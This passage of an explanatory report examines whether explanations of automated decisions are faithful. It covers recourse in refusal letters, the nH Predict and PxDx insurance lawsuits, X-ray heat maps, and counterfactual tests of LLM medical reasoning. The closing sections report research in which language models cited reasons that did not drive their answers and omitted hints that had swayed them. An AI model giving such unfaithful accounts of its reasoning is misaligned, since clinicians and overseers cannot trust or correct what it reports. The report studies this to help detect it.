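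Another question was whether the agency would approve the request if the person changed exactly the facts named in the explanation. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B scored 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B scored only 0.67. So the wording of the question matters a lot, but a weak judge will do poorly even with the right question. An organization needs some cases with known answers to find out whether its judge is reliable. If it already runs its rules as a program, it can run the changed facts through the program and doesn't need a judge.

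*RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in LLMs that both made and explained decisions. In one of its examples, two responses correctly reject a claim. One relies on a missed deadline, although a valid waiver excused it, while the other recognizes the waiver and rejects the claim for lack of coverage. Across six LLMs, an average of 40.2% of correct decisions came with incomplete justifications. The best of 17 existing evaluators detected these with an AUROC of only 0.58.

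However, completeness and recourse are different standards. In Arunkumar's data, 23% of the recourse-valid explanations were incomplete. A complete explanation can also offer no recourse if every reason is something the applicant can't change, such as citizenship.

### How far the results carry over

Recourse validity is a generous test. An explanation that cites both the assets and the home passes even if it advises the family only to reduce its assets, because the family could in principle change both. Arunkumar also tested the advice exactly as the LLMs had written it. When the prompt asked three small models what the person should change, their advice worked in 17% to 21% of cases, while 25% to 34% of the same explanations were recourse-valid. Thirteen models also wrote explanations addressed to the applicant, and the advice in these worked in 8% to 56% of cases, depending on the model.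 This test did not include the strongest commercial models, so it may understate what they can do.

The paper is a preprint by a single author, who alone checked the automatic reading of the explanations. In a sample of 200, the author and the automatic reading agreed about recourse in 95% of cases. Misread explanations are therefore unlikely to account for the main result, though nobody manually checked the step that extracted the advice.

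The choice of cases is a bigger obstacle to applying the percentages elsewhere. Arunkumar sampled uniformly from all possible combinations of facts, so a combination that almost never occurs counted as much as a common one. Under the housing rules, 2,204 of the 2,292 combinations that led to a refusal had at least two reasons. Real applicants probably have several disqualifying conditions much less often. The rules also covered benefits and access to computer systems, and they sorted each fact into a few tidy categories. An insurance file may instead contain conflicting reports, and a lender may use a score. So the 37% is not an estimate of how many real refusal letters fail. The logical result still applies to any insurer or lender that uses several independent rules.

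### Every reason, or only the main ones?

The obvious remedy is to list every reason. California already requires this when an insurer denies a policyholder's own claim, according to *Know the Regs to Use the Regs*, a post on the law blog Property Insurance Coverage Law. The written denial must list "all bases" for the decision, so the letter in the constructed example would have to mention both the late notice and the leak.

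American credit notices are shorter, partly because the CFPB commentary states that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. That advice makes more sense for a score with dozens of factors than for fixed rules, because an applicant who breaks five rules and learns of four will fail again. Arunkumar suggests that letters about benefits should give every reason or at least warn that there are more. The warning is shorter, but a full list is better when there are few rules, because an applicant can't fix a problem the letter doesn't name.

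*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) distinguishes two aims that short explanations can serve. Principal reasons justify the decision by showing what counted most against the applicant, while counterfactuals show her how to get a different result. An explanation that serves one aim well can serve the other badly. If a decision depended largely on race, a counterfactual might mention only a small debt that the applicant could repay, and she would not learn that she had grounds for a complaint.

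Barocas and colleagues also question the assumption that a person can change one feature without changing others. The woman who wanted a car loan could meet the 45% limit by earning an extra $267 a month. But if she takes a better-paid job, she loses her fourteen months of job history and fails the lender's twelve-month rule. That rule played no part in her first refusal, so she would not have learned of it even from a complete list of the reasons.

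To find the smallest change that would help, a lender also has to decide how much extra income counts as equal to another year in a job. It usually bases this on its own data, which don't measure how hard either change would be for this applicant. The advice may also conflict with her other needs, such as changing jobs to get better health insurance. The lender may replace its model before she can act on the advice, or approve her only at an interest rate she wouldn't accept.

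One response is to offer several counterfactuals, as Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) suggested in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, so that the applicant can choose the change that suits her. Barocas and colleagues see the appeal, but warn that enough examples could let someone reconstruct the lender's model, so lenders are unlikely to offer many. A lender that gives only a few can choose the ones that benefit it, such as those that lead to its most profitable interest rate. Barocas and colleagues therefore want the law to require lenders to disclose at least how they generate their explanations. The concern about reconstructing the model matters little for public benefits, where the rules are already published.

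### Scoring reasons by whether a change would work

Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, propose scoring each feature by the share of possible changes to it alone that would lead to approval, and using those scores to choose the reasons given in a refusal letter. In their example, a 24-year-old applicant has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve her with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor would always lead to approval, so that feature scores 1. Her age scores 0 because she can't change it.

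They tested the idea on three public credit datasets. For a simple model of home-equity loans, 41% of refused applicants could get approval by changing one feature, 37% had to change at least two, and 22% could do nothing. When letters listed the four features with the largest SHAP values, 77% of refused applicants received a letter with no feature that would reverse the refusal by itself. For 59%, no such feature existed. For the other 18%, one existed but the letter left it out. The SHAP letters may still have been accurate, because a feature can weigh heavily in a score even if changing it alone would not reverse the refusal.

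Applicants need to know not only which feature to change but also in which direction and by how much. Cheon and colleagues trained a credit model that would approve one applicant with an income of $4,100 a month only if that income fell by at least $581. Barocas and colleagues had thought it unrealistic that a real credit model would ever reward people for earning less, and this was a research model without the restrictions that many lenders impose. Still, a letter that listed only "monthly income" would have led the applicant to try to raise their income instead.

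For the family that wanted public housing, both the assets and the home would score zero, because changing only one of them would not reverse the refusal. When every feature scores zero, either the applicant can do nothing or she has to change several things together. Cheon and colleagues would warn applicants who need to make several changes together, but they suggest withholding explanations from those who can do nothing.

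Withholding the reasons would be a mistake, because an applicant who can't change the result may still need them to find an error in her file or challenge the rule. Regulation B also entitles a refused borrower to them. A lender could give the principal reasons and then state separately which changes would be enough for approval, or that none would be.

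## Insurance claims refused with an algorithm's help

A patient whose insurer stops paying for her care can find it hard to check why, because the insurer holds the software's output, the schedule of reviews and the notes of whoever made the decision. In two US class actions, patients allege that an algorithm made decisions that people should have made. One suit concerns nH Predict, a program that UnitedHealth Group uses to estimate how long patients will stay in nursing facilities. The other concerns PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", which Cigna uses to review some medical claims. Both insurers deny the allegation, and by August 2026 neither court had decided whether it was true.

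### What Gene Lokken's letters stated

In May 2022 Gene Lokken, 91, fell at home and broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth insured him under Medicare Advantage, in which private companies provide the benefits of Medicare, the public health insurance program mainly for older Americans. His estate and seven other plaintiffs give their account in the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024). Lokken spent about a month in a nursing facility without exercise while his bones healed, and then began physical therapy. UnitedHealth paid for his care from July 1 to July 20 and then stopped.

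It told Lokken that "More inpatient days at the skilled nursing facility are not medically necessary" and mentioned a plan for a safe discharge. This is a conclusion, much like telling a loan applicant that she missed the qualifying score. Medicare pays for a stay in a skilled nursing facility only if the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and, in practice, can get it only as an inpatient. Lokken might have failed this test because he no longer needed daily therapy, or because he could have had it at home. His family would have needed different evidence to dispute each reason.

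They appealed, and UnitedHealth gave more specific reasons in a letter of about August 1. It wrote that Lokken had no acute medical issues, since he fed himself and needed little help with hygiene and grooming. His family could check these statements, but a man who can feed himself may still need daily therapy to walk again. The physical therapist's notes recorded weakness and reduced mobility. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth stopped paying without reviewing those notes. If so, it based its reasons on only part of his file, and a log of the documents the reviewer opened would show this.

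Lokken stayed in the facility at his own expense, for $12,000 to $14,000 a month, until he died in July 2023.

### How nH Predict enters the decision

The plaintiffs take much of their description of nH Predict from reporting by the news outlet STAT. The program compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of six million earlier patients to estimate how long she will stay. It belongs to naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020 and renamed Home & Community Care in 2024, as Becker's reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

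The two sides disagree about what happens next. UnitedHealth Group gives its fullest public answer in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), which relies on sworn declarations by its staff.

| | Plaintiffs' allegation | UnitedHealth's account |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the estimate | It fixes the day on which payment stops | It helps staff and families plan for discharge |
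| Care coordinators (nurses and therapists) | They must keep stays within 1% of the predicted days or face discipline | They use the estimate to help set review dates, but rely on their own clinical judgment |
| Who refuses | Staff follow the program instead of assessing the patient | Only a physician refuses, under Medicare's criteria and without relying on the program |
| Access to the estimate | Staff withhold the report as proprietary | The program gives information to facilities, patients and families |

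It is unclear from the complaint whether the alleged 1% target applied to each patient or to an average over many patients. If it applied to each patient, a coordinator would have almost no room for judgment, since 1% of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. If it applied to the average, a coordinator could balance a long stay against a short one.

Even by UnitedHealth's own account, the program still plays a part in the decision process. Near the review date, a coordinator collects the patient's records from the facility. The coordinator can approve more days but can't refuse them, and refers any doubtful case to a physician, the medical director. The program's estimate therefore helps determine when a patient first risks a refusal, even if the medical director never sees the estimate.

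Suppose a patient recovers enough by day 16 that she no longer meets Medicare's test. If the coordinator, guided by the estimate, reviews her case on day 17, UnitedHealth stops paying at about that time. If the coordinator had chosen day 24, UnitedHealth would have paid for another week. On either date, the physician would truthfully give the same reason, that she no longer met the test, but this doesn't explain why the insurer reviewed her case when it did.

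An early review matters more for a patient whose need is debatable, because physicians can disagree about her case and each extra review raises the chance that one of them will refuse coverage. Glennette Kell, another plaintiff, received notices on September 14, September 26 and October 5, 2023, all ending her coverage for the same leg injury. An outside reviewer reversed the first on September 27, a day after UnitedHealth issued the second.

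The estimate also reflects how long similar people stayed, which may differ from how long they needed to stay. If insurers ended some of those earlier stays too soon, the data from them would make the program's estimates shorter. UnitedHealth has not conceded that this happened, and checking would require the underlying data.

UnitedHealth's description of its practice has also varied, at least in the court's summary. In February 2025 the judge wrote that the company "denies any use of nH Predict", citing a footnote in a July 2024 brief. In its 2026 memorandum, the company described care coordinators using the program. The footnote may have concerned only the program's use in refusing care. But the company also wrote in the memorandum that coordinators have not used nH Predict in any part of *prior authorization*, an insurer's approval of a treatment before it begins, since May 2023. This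 implies that they did before then, though the company maintains that medical directors never relied on it to refuse a request.

### What the patient can find out

Medicare patients in nursing facilities get their reasons in two stages. The facility first gives the patient a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage, which states that her covered care is ending. She gets a second document, the Detailed Explanation of Non-Coverage, only if she appeals. According to UnitedHealth Group, Medicare regulates the content of both.

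Giving the detailed reason only after a patient challenges the decision makes sense if the aim is to save paperwork, but she needs that reason to judge whether an appeal is worthwhile. She may also have only a couple of days to decide. Kell learned on September 14 that her coverage would end on September 16.

The detailed explanation may not reveal much about how the decision was made either. According to the complaint, Kell asked after each refusal for the name of the doctor who had decided she no longer needed care, and UnitedHealth wouldn't give it to her. The plaintiffs also allege that the company rarely shares nH Predict's reports with patients or their doctors, but they allege this "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they believe but can't yet prove.

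A patient can appeal without the physician's name or the report, because the reviewer has to decide whether she needs care, and her own doctor can give evidence on that. But if she suspects that nobody considered her case individually, she needs the name to ask what the physician had read, and the report to compare the predicted discharge date with the day her coverage ended.

A match between those dates would not prove her suspicion. A good forecast should often be right, and UnitedHealth says coordinators schedule reviews partly by the forecast, so some refusals would fall near the predicted date anyway. A better test would use patients who recovered much more slowly than nH Predict had forecast. If UnitedHealth usually paid for their extra days, its physicians were probably following the medical records. If it stopped paying on the predicted date despite notes of slow progress, the forecast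 was probably causing the refusals, whatever reason the letters gave.

### Why the court is asking who decided

In the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five of the seven state-law claims in the original suit because the federal Medicare Act overrides state law on the same subject. He kept the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth states in its plan documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions about care. The judge could compare the company's conduct with that promise without ruling on Medicare's standards.

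Patients must normally finish Medicare's appeals process before they sue, and none of the plaintiffs had. Judge Tunheim excused them because they alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new refusal whenever a patient won an appeal, and that it paid the few claims that got close to the end of the process so that no case reached a court. He had to treat these allegations as true at that stage, so his ruling lets the suit continue but doesn't establish that UnitedHealth did either.

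The remaining dispute is therefore about whether a program made the decisions that UnitedHealth's documents reserve for people. Lokken's estate doesn't have to prove that he needed more therapy, and if a program did make those decisions, UnitedHealth could lose even if every refusal was medically correct. Frequent mistakes by its physicians, on the other hand, wouldn't rule out a win for the company.

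The plaintiffs also claim that their plans entitled them to written statements "accurately listing all bases" for a refusal. This is the closest the case comes to a demand for the real reasons. UnitedHealth replies that the plaintiffs haven't pointed to a provision with those words, and identifies a weaker one that promises a written statement that "explains why we said no". Even this wording seems to require the real reason, since a statement that gives some other reason doesn't explain the refusal. But the company also noted that the plaintiffs hadn't requested any of the documents then in dispute to support this claim, and they have focused mostly on who made the decisions.

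### The records UnitedHealth has to produce

UnitedHealth wanted to begin with the narrow question of whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases, and then ask for judgment in its favor. The court refused to divide the case this way. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued by a magistrate judge in March, settled a further dispute about documents.

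UnitedHealth must hand over documents about how nH Predict works, what its developers hoped to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. It must also produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the care coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations about care after a hospital stay. The magistrate judge also ordered it to produce material from its internal AI Review Board and documents on the savings it expected from buying naviHealth. Some records go back to January 2017, more than two years before naviHealth began this work for UnitedHealth, so that the plaintiffs can see what changed.

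The company does not have to hand over the program's data, rules, source code or underlying medical guidelines, because the magistrate judge considered them irrelevant to a claim about broken promises. This is reasonable for the contract claim, since finding out whether staff followed the estimates requires the estimates, the staff's instructions and a record of what they did, and the formula adds little. But without the data and rules, the plaintiffs can't work out why the program expected a particular patient to leave on a particular day, or whether it underestimated the needs of patients like her. The case could therefore establish that an algorithm drove the refusals without explaining any of its estimates.

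The magistrate judge also cited a US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase gives the plaintiffs good grounds to ask for documents. It is weaker evidence about the algorithm's role, because naviHealth's staff, training and review procedures came in at the same time, and stricter reviewers alone could have produced the same increase. The records on incentives and training may help separate these explanations.

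UnitedHealth argues that the plaintiffs start from a "faulty premise" because nH Predict doesn't make coverage decisions. The magistrate judge left that question for later. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to let them represent other patients, and requires both sides to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

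In the most recent dispute, UnitedHealth Group asked in August 2026 to add a defense based on the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts generally won't let customers recover damages by attacking a price filed with a regulator (*Defendants' Motion to Amend*, 2026). The plaintiffs argue that the company is more than a year late (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). One of their measures of damages is the extra amount members paid for a plan in which people were supposed to review claims. On this theory, a false account of how the insurer decides harms every member who paid for human review, including those whose claims it approved.

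### What a 90% reversal rate can show

The plaintiffs claim in the complaint that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". They base this figure on an allegation, again made upon information and belief, that over 90% of refusals are reversed on an internal appeal or by an administrative law judge, an official who hears disputes with government agencies. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal.

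Even if both numbers were right, they would not give an error rate for all refusals. Suppose UnitedHealth refuses 100,000 claims, 200 patients appeal and 180 of them win. Nobody has checked the other 99,800 refusals, so the company's error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all of those were correct, to 99.98%, if all were wrong. The reversal rate can't narrow that range unless the patients who appeal resemble those who don't. They probably differ, because a patient with a strong case, a determined family or a helpful doctor is more likely to appeal.

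The 0.2% figure also comes from a different group. The plaintiffs took it from a study of plans sold in 2021 on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, whose customers are mostly too young for Medicare. Older patients in nursing facilities might appeal more often because they face large bills within days, or less often because they are too ill.

The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth usually doesn't contest cases that reach an administrative law judge, and either defaults or agrees to pay. If so, many of the reversals at that stage happened because the company chose not to fight, and are weak evidence of whether the patient needed care. That weakens the number further.

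Medicare sends disputes about ending care to outside bodies called Quality Improvement Organizations. Three of the first five patients in the complaint, Kell, Carol Clemens and Frank Perry, appealed to these bodies, winning once and losing nine times between them. They are not a fair sample either, since a patient who wins has less reason to sue. The alleged 90% also seems to leave out these reviews, because it covers only internal appeals and hearings before a judge. The nine losses therefore don't refute it, but they show that the success rate can depend heavily on which stage of the process is counted.

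A reversal also does not test the program directly. nH Predict estimates a length of stay, so the natural measure of its error is how many days the estimate is off. A physician could wrongly refuse care without looking at the estimate. A reviewer could also reverse a reasonable refusal because the patient sent in new records or got worse in the meantime.

A reversal rate measures whether refusals were right, not whether the stated reasons were the real ones. A medical director might conclude from the records that a patient no longer needs daily therapy, give that as the reason, and be overturned on appeal. The reason would be mistaken, but it would still be the real one. A coordinator might instead end coverage to meet a target, while the letter cites the patient's good progress. If the patient really was ready to go home, the reviewer would uphold the refusal even though the stated reason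 wasn't the real one.

A high reversal rate should still encourage patients to appeal, and it gives a regulator cause to have physicians re-review a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed. That review would produce a real error rate. To check the reasons as well, the regulator would have to compare each refusal letter with the algorithm's estimate, the review date and the notes that the medical director wrote at the time.

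### Cigna and PxDx

The dispute over PxDx concerns claims for individual services. Patients sued Cigna in a California federal court in July 2023, alleging that it used an algorithm to reject hundreds of thousands of claims automatically, although California law required it to examine each one. Cigna called the suit "baseless", according to Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, and said only a small subset of services goes through PxDx. It later argued that the plaintiffs had assumed an "illegal scheme" without alleging facts to show one, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*.

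As its name suggests, PxDx compares the procedure on a claim with the diagnosis. If it uses a fixed list of acceptable pairs, its decision path is much simpler than nH Predict's and resembles the 45% limit in the car-loan example. Suppose a doctor orders a vitamin test for a patient with fatigue and a bone disease, but writes only "fatigue" on the claim. The insurer's list includes the test for bone disease but not for fatigue, so the software rejects the claim.

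A faithful letter would explain that the insurer doesn't cover this test for the diagnosis on the claim. The patient would show it to her doctor, who would notice the missing diagnosis and send a corrected claim. If the letter instead gave "not medically necessary" as the reason, she would probably think someone had weighed her symptoms and disagreed with her doctor. She might give up, or the doctor might write a long defense of the test when adding the missing code would have been enough.

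An insurer could fairly defend the software in such a case because a list applies the same rule to everyone, costs little to run and leaves no doubt about what caused the refusal. The same cannot be said of a tired physician's review. Such a list also makes it easy to give the real reason for a refusal, since the insurer only has to print the rule that triggered it.

Cigna holds the record that connects a particular refusal with PxDx, and this has shaped the lawsuit. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the judge accepted Cigna's argument that three plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. Cigna had submitted a sworn statement from one of its doctors.

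This result supports Cigna's reply that the plaintiffs had blamed PxDx for refusals it didn't make. It also shows that the patients couldn't tell which process lay behind their refusals, even with their letters and the help of lawyers, although Cigna evidently could. If the letters had stated how Cigna reached each decision, the plaintiffs could have settled the point before they sued.

The same judge dismissed some claims because the plaintiffs had missed deadlines in their benefit plans. Patients who learn only later how an insurer decides can easily miss these deadlines, because a person who believes that a doctor considered her claim may see no reason to object.

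In the March 30, 2025 ruling, Judge Dale Drozd also found that "all plaintiffs have failed to sufficiently allege facts stating a claim" for denial of benefits. But he allowed them to try again and let other parts of the suit go ahead, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). The number of plaintiffs has since fallen from six to two. The latest to leave was Abdulhussein Abbas, whose claims both sides agreed to dismiss in the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of August 12.

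Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents in the case, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Its witnesses testify once for both this case and a similar one in Connecticut, and the parties scheduled the last company representative's testimony for October 13 to 15, 2026. They proposed October 29 as the deadline for the plaintiffs to ask to represent other patients. The court has set the trial for November 30, 2027. Until someone presents those documents in open court, the public has no finding about how PxDx worked or how closely anyone read its refusals.

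### Does a doctor's signature make the reason more faithful?

Critics of both insurers want a person to make the decision, but whether human review improves the reasons depends on what the reviewer does. NFP, an insurance broker, wrote in its note on the Cigna ruling that several state legislatures were considering laws on health insurers' use of AI in coverage decisions.

Suppose a medical director opens the file without seeing any prediction, reads the therapist's notes and writes that the patient now walks safely and needs therapy only twice a week. That reason accurately reflects the physician's judgment, and someone else can check it against the notes. UnitedHealth describes its reviews this way. The company trains new medical directors for eight to twelve weeks and says each one assesses patients individually.

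Suppose a doctor approves fifty of the software's refusals with one signature, and the letters to patients mention medical judgment. Each patient will think a doctor considered her case, so the letter describes the decision less accurately than a notice saying that a computer applied a list.

A signature can also hide a reason that the company would rather not state. For example, a coordinator may think a patient should stay another week but, having already exceeded a target for the month, refer the case to a physician with a note that stresses the patient's progress. The physician reads the note, agrees with it and refuses the extra week. The physician's reason is sincere, but the coordinator would not have referred the case that day without the target. The plaintiffs allege this kind of pressure at UnitedHealth, which the company disputes. Records of pay and discipline are therefore relevant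 to why care was refused, even though they contain nothing about any patient's health.

A physician who reviews a claim can notice something the program missed, such as a second fall or a spouse who can't help at home, and approve care that the estimate would have cut short. A named physician can also answer questions under oath. But these advantages depend on the physician having time to read the file and freedom to disagree. One can measure both from ordinary records of how long each file was open and how often physicians departed from the software's estimate.

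UnitedHealth reports about 122 medical directors and 1,500 coordinators who work on continuing stays, or roughly twelve coordinators for each physician. Whether that is enough physicians depends on how many cases the coordinators refer to them. A law that requires only a human decision would allow the staffing either way. To improve the reasons given for refusals, it would also have to require reviewers to record, before the refusal letter is written, what they read and concluded.

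### Home and car claims

*Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer's Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026), a legal commentary in the National Law Review, suggests that the UnitedHealth discovery ruling could apply widely, because insurers of every kind increasingly use AI to evaluate or refuse claims without human review. The ruling would encourage a homeowner or driver to ask for the same records. But it relied on a promise that clinical staff and physicians would decide claims, and an ordinary home or car policy may contain nothing comparable. A magistrate judge's decision about documents also doesn't bind courts elsewhere.

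A homeowner might do better to rely on the duty to give reasons. California requires an insurer that refuses a policyholder's own claim to list all the bases for its decision. Suppose a program classifies the damage in photographs of a roof as wear, and an adjuster then refuses the claim because the policy excludes wear. If the adjuster climbed onto the roof and reached the same view, the refusal letter can describe what the adjuster saw. If the adjuster only accepted the program's classification, the refusal is based on that classification and the photographs, and the homeowner could argue that the insurer has to disclose both. She could then point out any errors, such as a photograph that shows a neighbor's roof or was taken before the storm.

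### The missing evidence on language models

Neither lawsuit concerns a large language model. nH Predict, as both sides describe it, estimates the length of a patient's stay from similar patients, and PxDx compares codes. An insurer that gave an LLM the policy and the claim file would face an additional problem, because the model might refuse the claim on one run and approve it on the next, or refuse it twice for different reasons.

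There is no evidence on how often this would happen with real insurance claims. The nearest experiment, by Zhao and colleagues (described in the previous section), measured whether justifications were complete, so it doesn't show whether a policyholder who sent in the same file again would get the same answer.

An insurer could check this cheaply by running a few hundred closed claims through the model several times each. It should record the decisions and the reasons separately, because a refusal can stay the same while its reason changes, as Alice's did. That change would matter to a policyholder who tried to appeal.

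## Explanations of AI advice to clinicians

A clinician can still reject a diagnosis or treatment that hospital software suggests, so the explanation should help her notice when the software is wrong. An unfaithful explanation can sometimes do this. If a language model writes that a scan shows a fluid-filled cyst, and the radiologist can see that the mass is solid, she will doubt the diagnosis whether or not the supposed cyst influenced it. But if the software recommends urgent treatment because someone typed a potassium level of 6.1 instead of 4.1, and the explanation cites the patient's age and kidney disease, the doctor has no particular reason to check the potassium.

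### Heat maps on scans

A model that reads chest X-rays usually returns a probability for each condition it looks for. A *saliency map* is a colored overlay marking the parts of the image that most influenced one of these probabilities. The occlusion method makes this map by covering a small square of the X-ray, running the model again, recording how far the probability falls, and repeating this for every other square. Grad-CAM, another common method, avoids the repeated runs by measuring how strongly each region of a coarse grid inside the network raises the probability.

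Such a map can show a radiologist which area of the image influenced the model's output, but not which feature in that area did. If the map highlights the lower left lung, the model may have responded to an infection, an old scar or a rib.

Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes a 2022 study, led by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta, that compared seven saliency methods with radiologists' markings. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of findings on chest X-rays to provide the reference, and three others outlined the same findings as a human benchmark. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the area two outlines shared by the total area they covered together. If a heat map and a radiologist's outline each cover 10 square centimeters and share 5, the overlap is 5/15, or 0.33.

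Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but its overlap with the reference averaged 24% lower than the benchmark radiologists'. It did worst on small or intricately shaped findings, and the gap for lung lesions was 76%. It did better than the radiologists on two of the ten findings, including consolidation, where fluid or pus fills part of the lung.

These numbers measure agreement with radiologists, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. The model recognized tubes, pacemakers and other devices almost perfectly, yet the brightest point on the map fell on the device in only 36% of cases. Grad-CAM may have highlighted areas the model didn't use, or the model may have recognized the devices from something nearby, in which case the map was faithful. The researchers acknowledged that they couldn't tell whether the model or the method was at fault. To find out, they would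 have had to blank out the bright areas and see whether the model's probability fell.

### Removing one fact from a medical question

Researchers can run that kind of test on a language model by editing the text it receives. In the introductory example of *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70%. Its explanations cited age, skills and personal traits but never gender.

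The researchers applied the same idea to MedQA, a collection of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. A second LLM lists the facts in each question, such as the patient's vital signs, and rewrites the question once for each fact, leaving that fact out. The model under test then answers every version 50 times and explains each answer. The researchers removed facts instead of changing them because it is hard to know how a small change in a clinical value should affect the answer.

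The next step is to measure how much each removal shifted the answers. Let *P*(*y*) be the share of runs in which the model gives answer *y* to the original question, and *P′*(*y*) its share after the removal. The effect of the fact is

$$\text{effect}=\sum_y P'(y)\,\ln\frac{P'(y)}{P(y)}$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the shares stay the same and grows as they become more different. Matton and colleagues then measure how often the explanations cite each fact as an influence. The faithfulness score is the correlation, across the facts in a question, between each fact's effect and how often the explanations cite it. The score is close to 1 if the explanations mostly cite the facts that affect the model's answers, and negative if they mostly cite the others.

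Suppose a model deciding whether to admit a patient with chest pain originally answers "admit" in 80% of runs and "send home" in 20%.

| Fact removed | "Admit" after removal | Effect | Explanations citing the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart tracing (ECG) | 40% | 0.38 | 10% |
| Smoking history | 70% | 0.03 | 60% |
| Blood pressure | 75% | 0.01 | 90% |

For the heart tracing, the calculation is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2) = 0.38. The tracing matters far more than anything else but hardly appears in the explanations, so the faithfulness score is −0.95. If the explanations had cited the tracing 90% of the time and blood pressure 10%, the score would have been 0.82.

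On 30 MedQA questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50 for faithfulness, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. These scores are very uncertain (Claude's could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.01 and 0.59), so they don't show that GPT-3.5, the oldest model, gave the most faithful explanations. They do suggest that the facts all three models cited only loosely matched the facts that influenced their answers. Clinical test results tended to have relatively large effects on the answers, but the models cited some of them often and others rarely.

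One of the questions asks about the long-term management of a 19-year-old woman with anorexia who collapses at cheerleading practice. Her mental status on arrival affected Claude's answers most, with an effect of 0.32, but none of its explanations cited it. Nearly all of them cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had effects of 0.07 and 0.10. A doctor who relied on such an explanation might measure her blood pressure again but would not think to check whether she had been alert and oriented.

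The LLM that rewrites the questions sometimes makes mistakes. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when facts are correlated, because the model may infer a missing fact from one that remains. All three models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Newer models and redundant clues

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. Each model answered with written reasoning. The researchers then blacked out the part of the question behind one reasoning step at a time and asked again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps, and the researchers conclude that the stated reasons were often not the real ones.

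They also found that removing a step corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right ones wrong, but the two rates are based on very different numbers of questions. GPT-5 answered 92 of the 100 questions correctly, so its rate of corrected answers is based on only eight. Average accuracy fell by 1 to 5 percentage points after the removals. For Claude and Gemini, the difference between the two rates was also small enough to be due to chance.

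The 10% figure is also hard to interpret because of how steps are tested. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of ways to grade medical reasoning by LLMs, points out that removing one step can't distinguish an unnecessary step from one that repeats what remains. For example, if a patient has a fever, a high white cell count and a cloudy patch on the X-ray, all pointing to pneumonia, removing any one of them may leave the diagnosis unchanged even if the model relied on all three. An auditor therefore has to remove facts in combination as well as one at a time, as with the family refused public housing on two grounds.

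*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested several LLMs on 150 MedQA questions and found that the reasons they gave often had less influence on their answers when the answers were correct than when they were incorrect. Redundant clues might explain this strange result too. If the easy cases contain many clues that agree, a model will usually get them right, and removing one cited clue will seldom change the answer. The paper warns that a model can also reach the right diagnosis by relying on the wrong finding, and may then fail when the pattern changes. Both explanations could be true of different questions. In either case, a hospital can't infer from an LLM's high exam score that its reasons are faithful.

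More capable models may give better reasons for their answers. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own answer to it would change, and larger models succeeded much more consistently. But the tasks weren't medical, and a model that can find an edit that reverses its answer may still fail to report what produced that answer.

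### Slipping the model a hint

It is difficult to establish which facts in a medical record an LLM used. Researchers can avoid this problem by adding an influence of their own. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one option. If the model switches to that option, the hint almost certainly caused the switch, and a complete explanation would mention it.

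*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used this test in 2025. They used six kinds of hint, including a suggestion from the user, a visual pattern and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint had swayed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a doctor shouldn't trust an explanation more because it is long.

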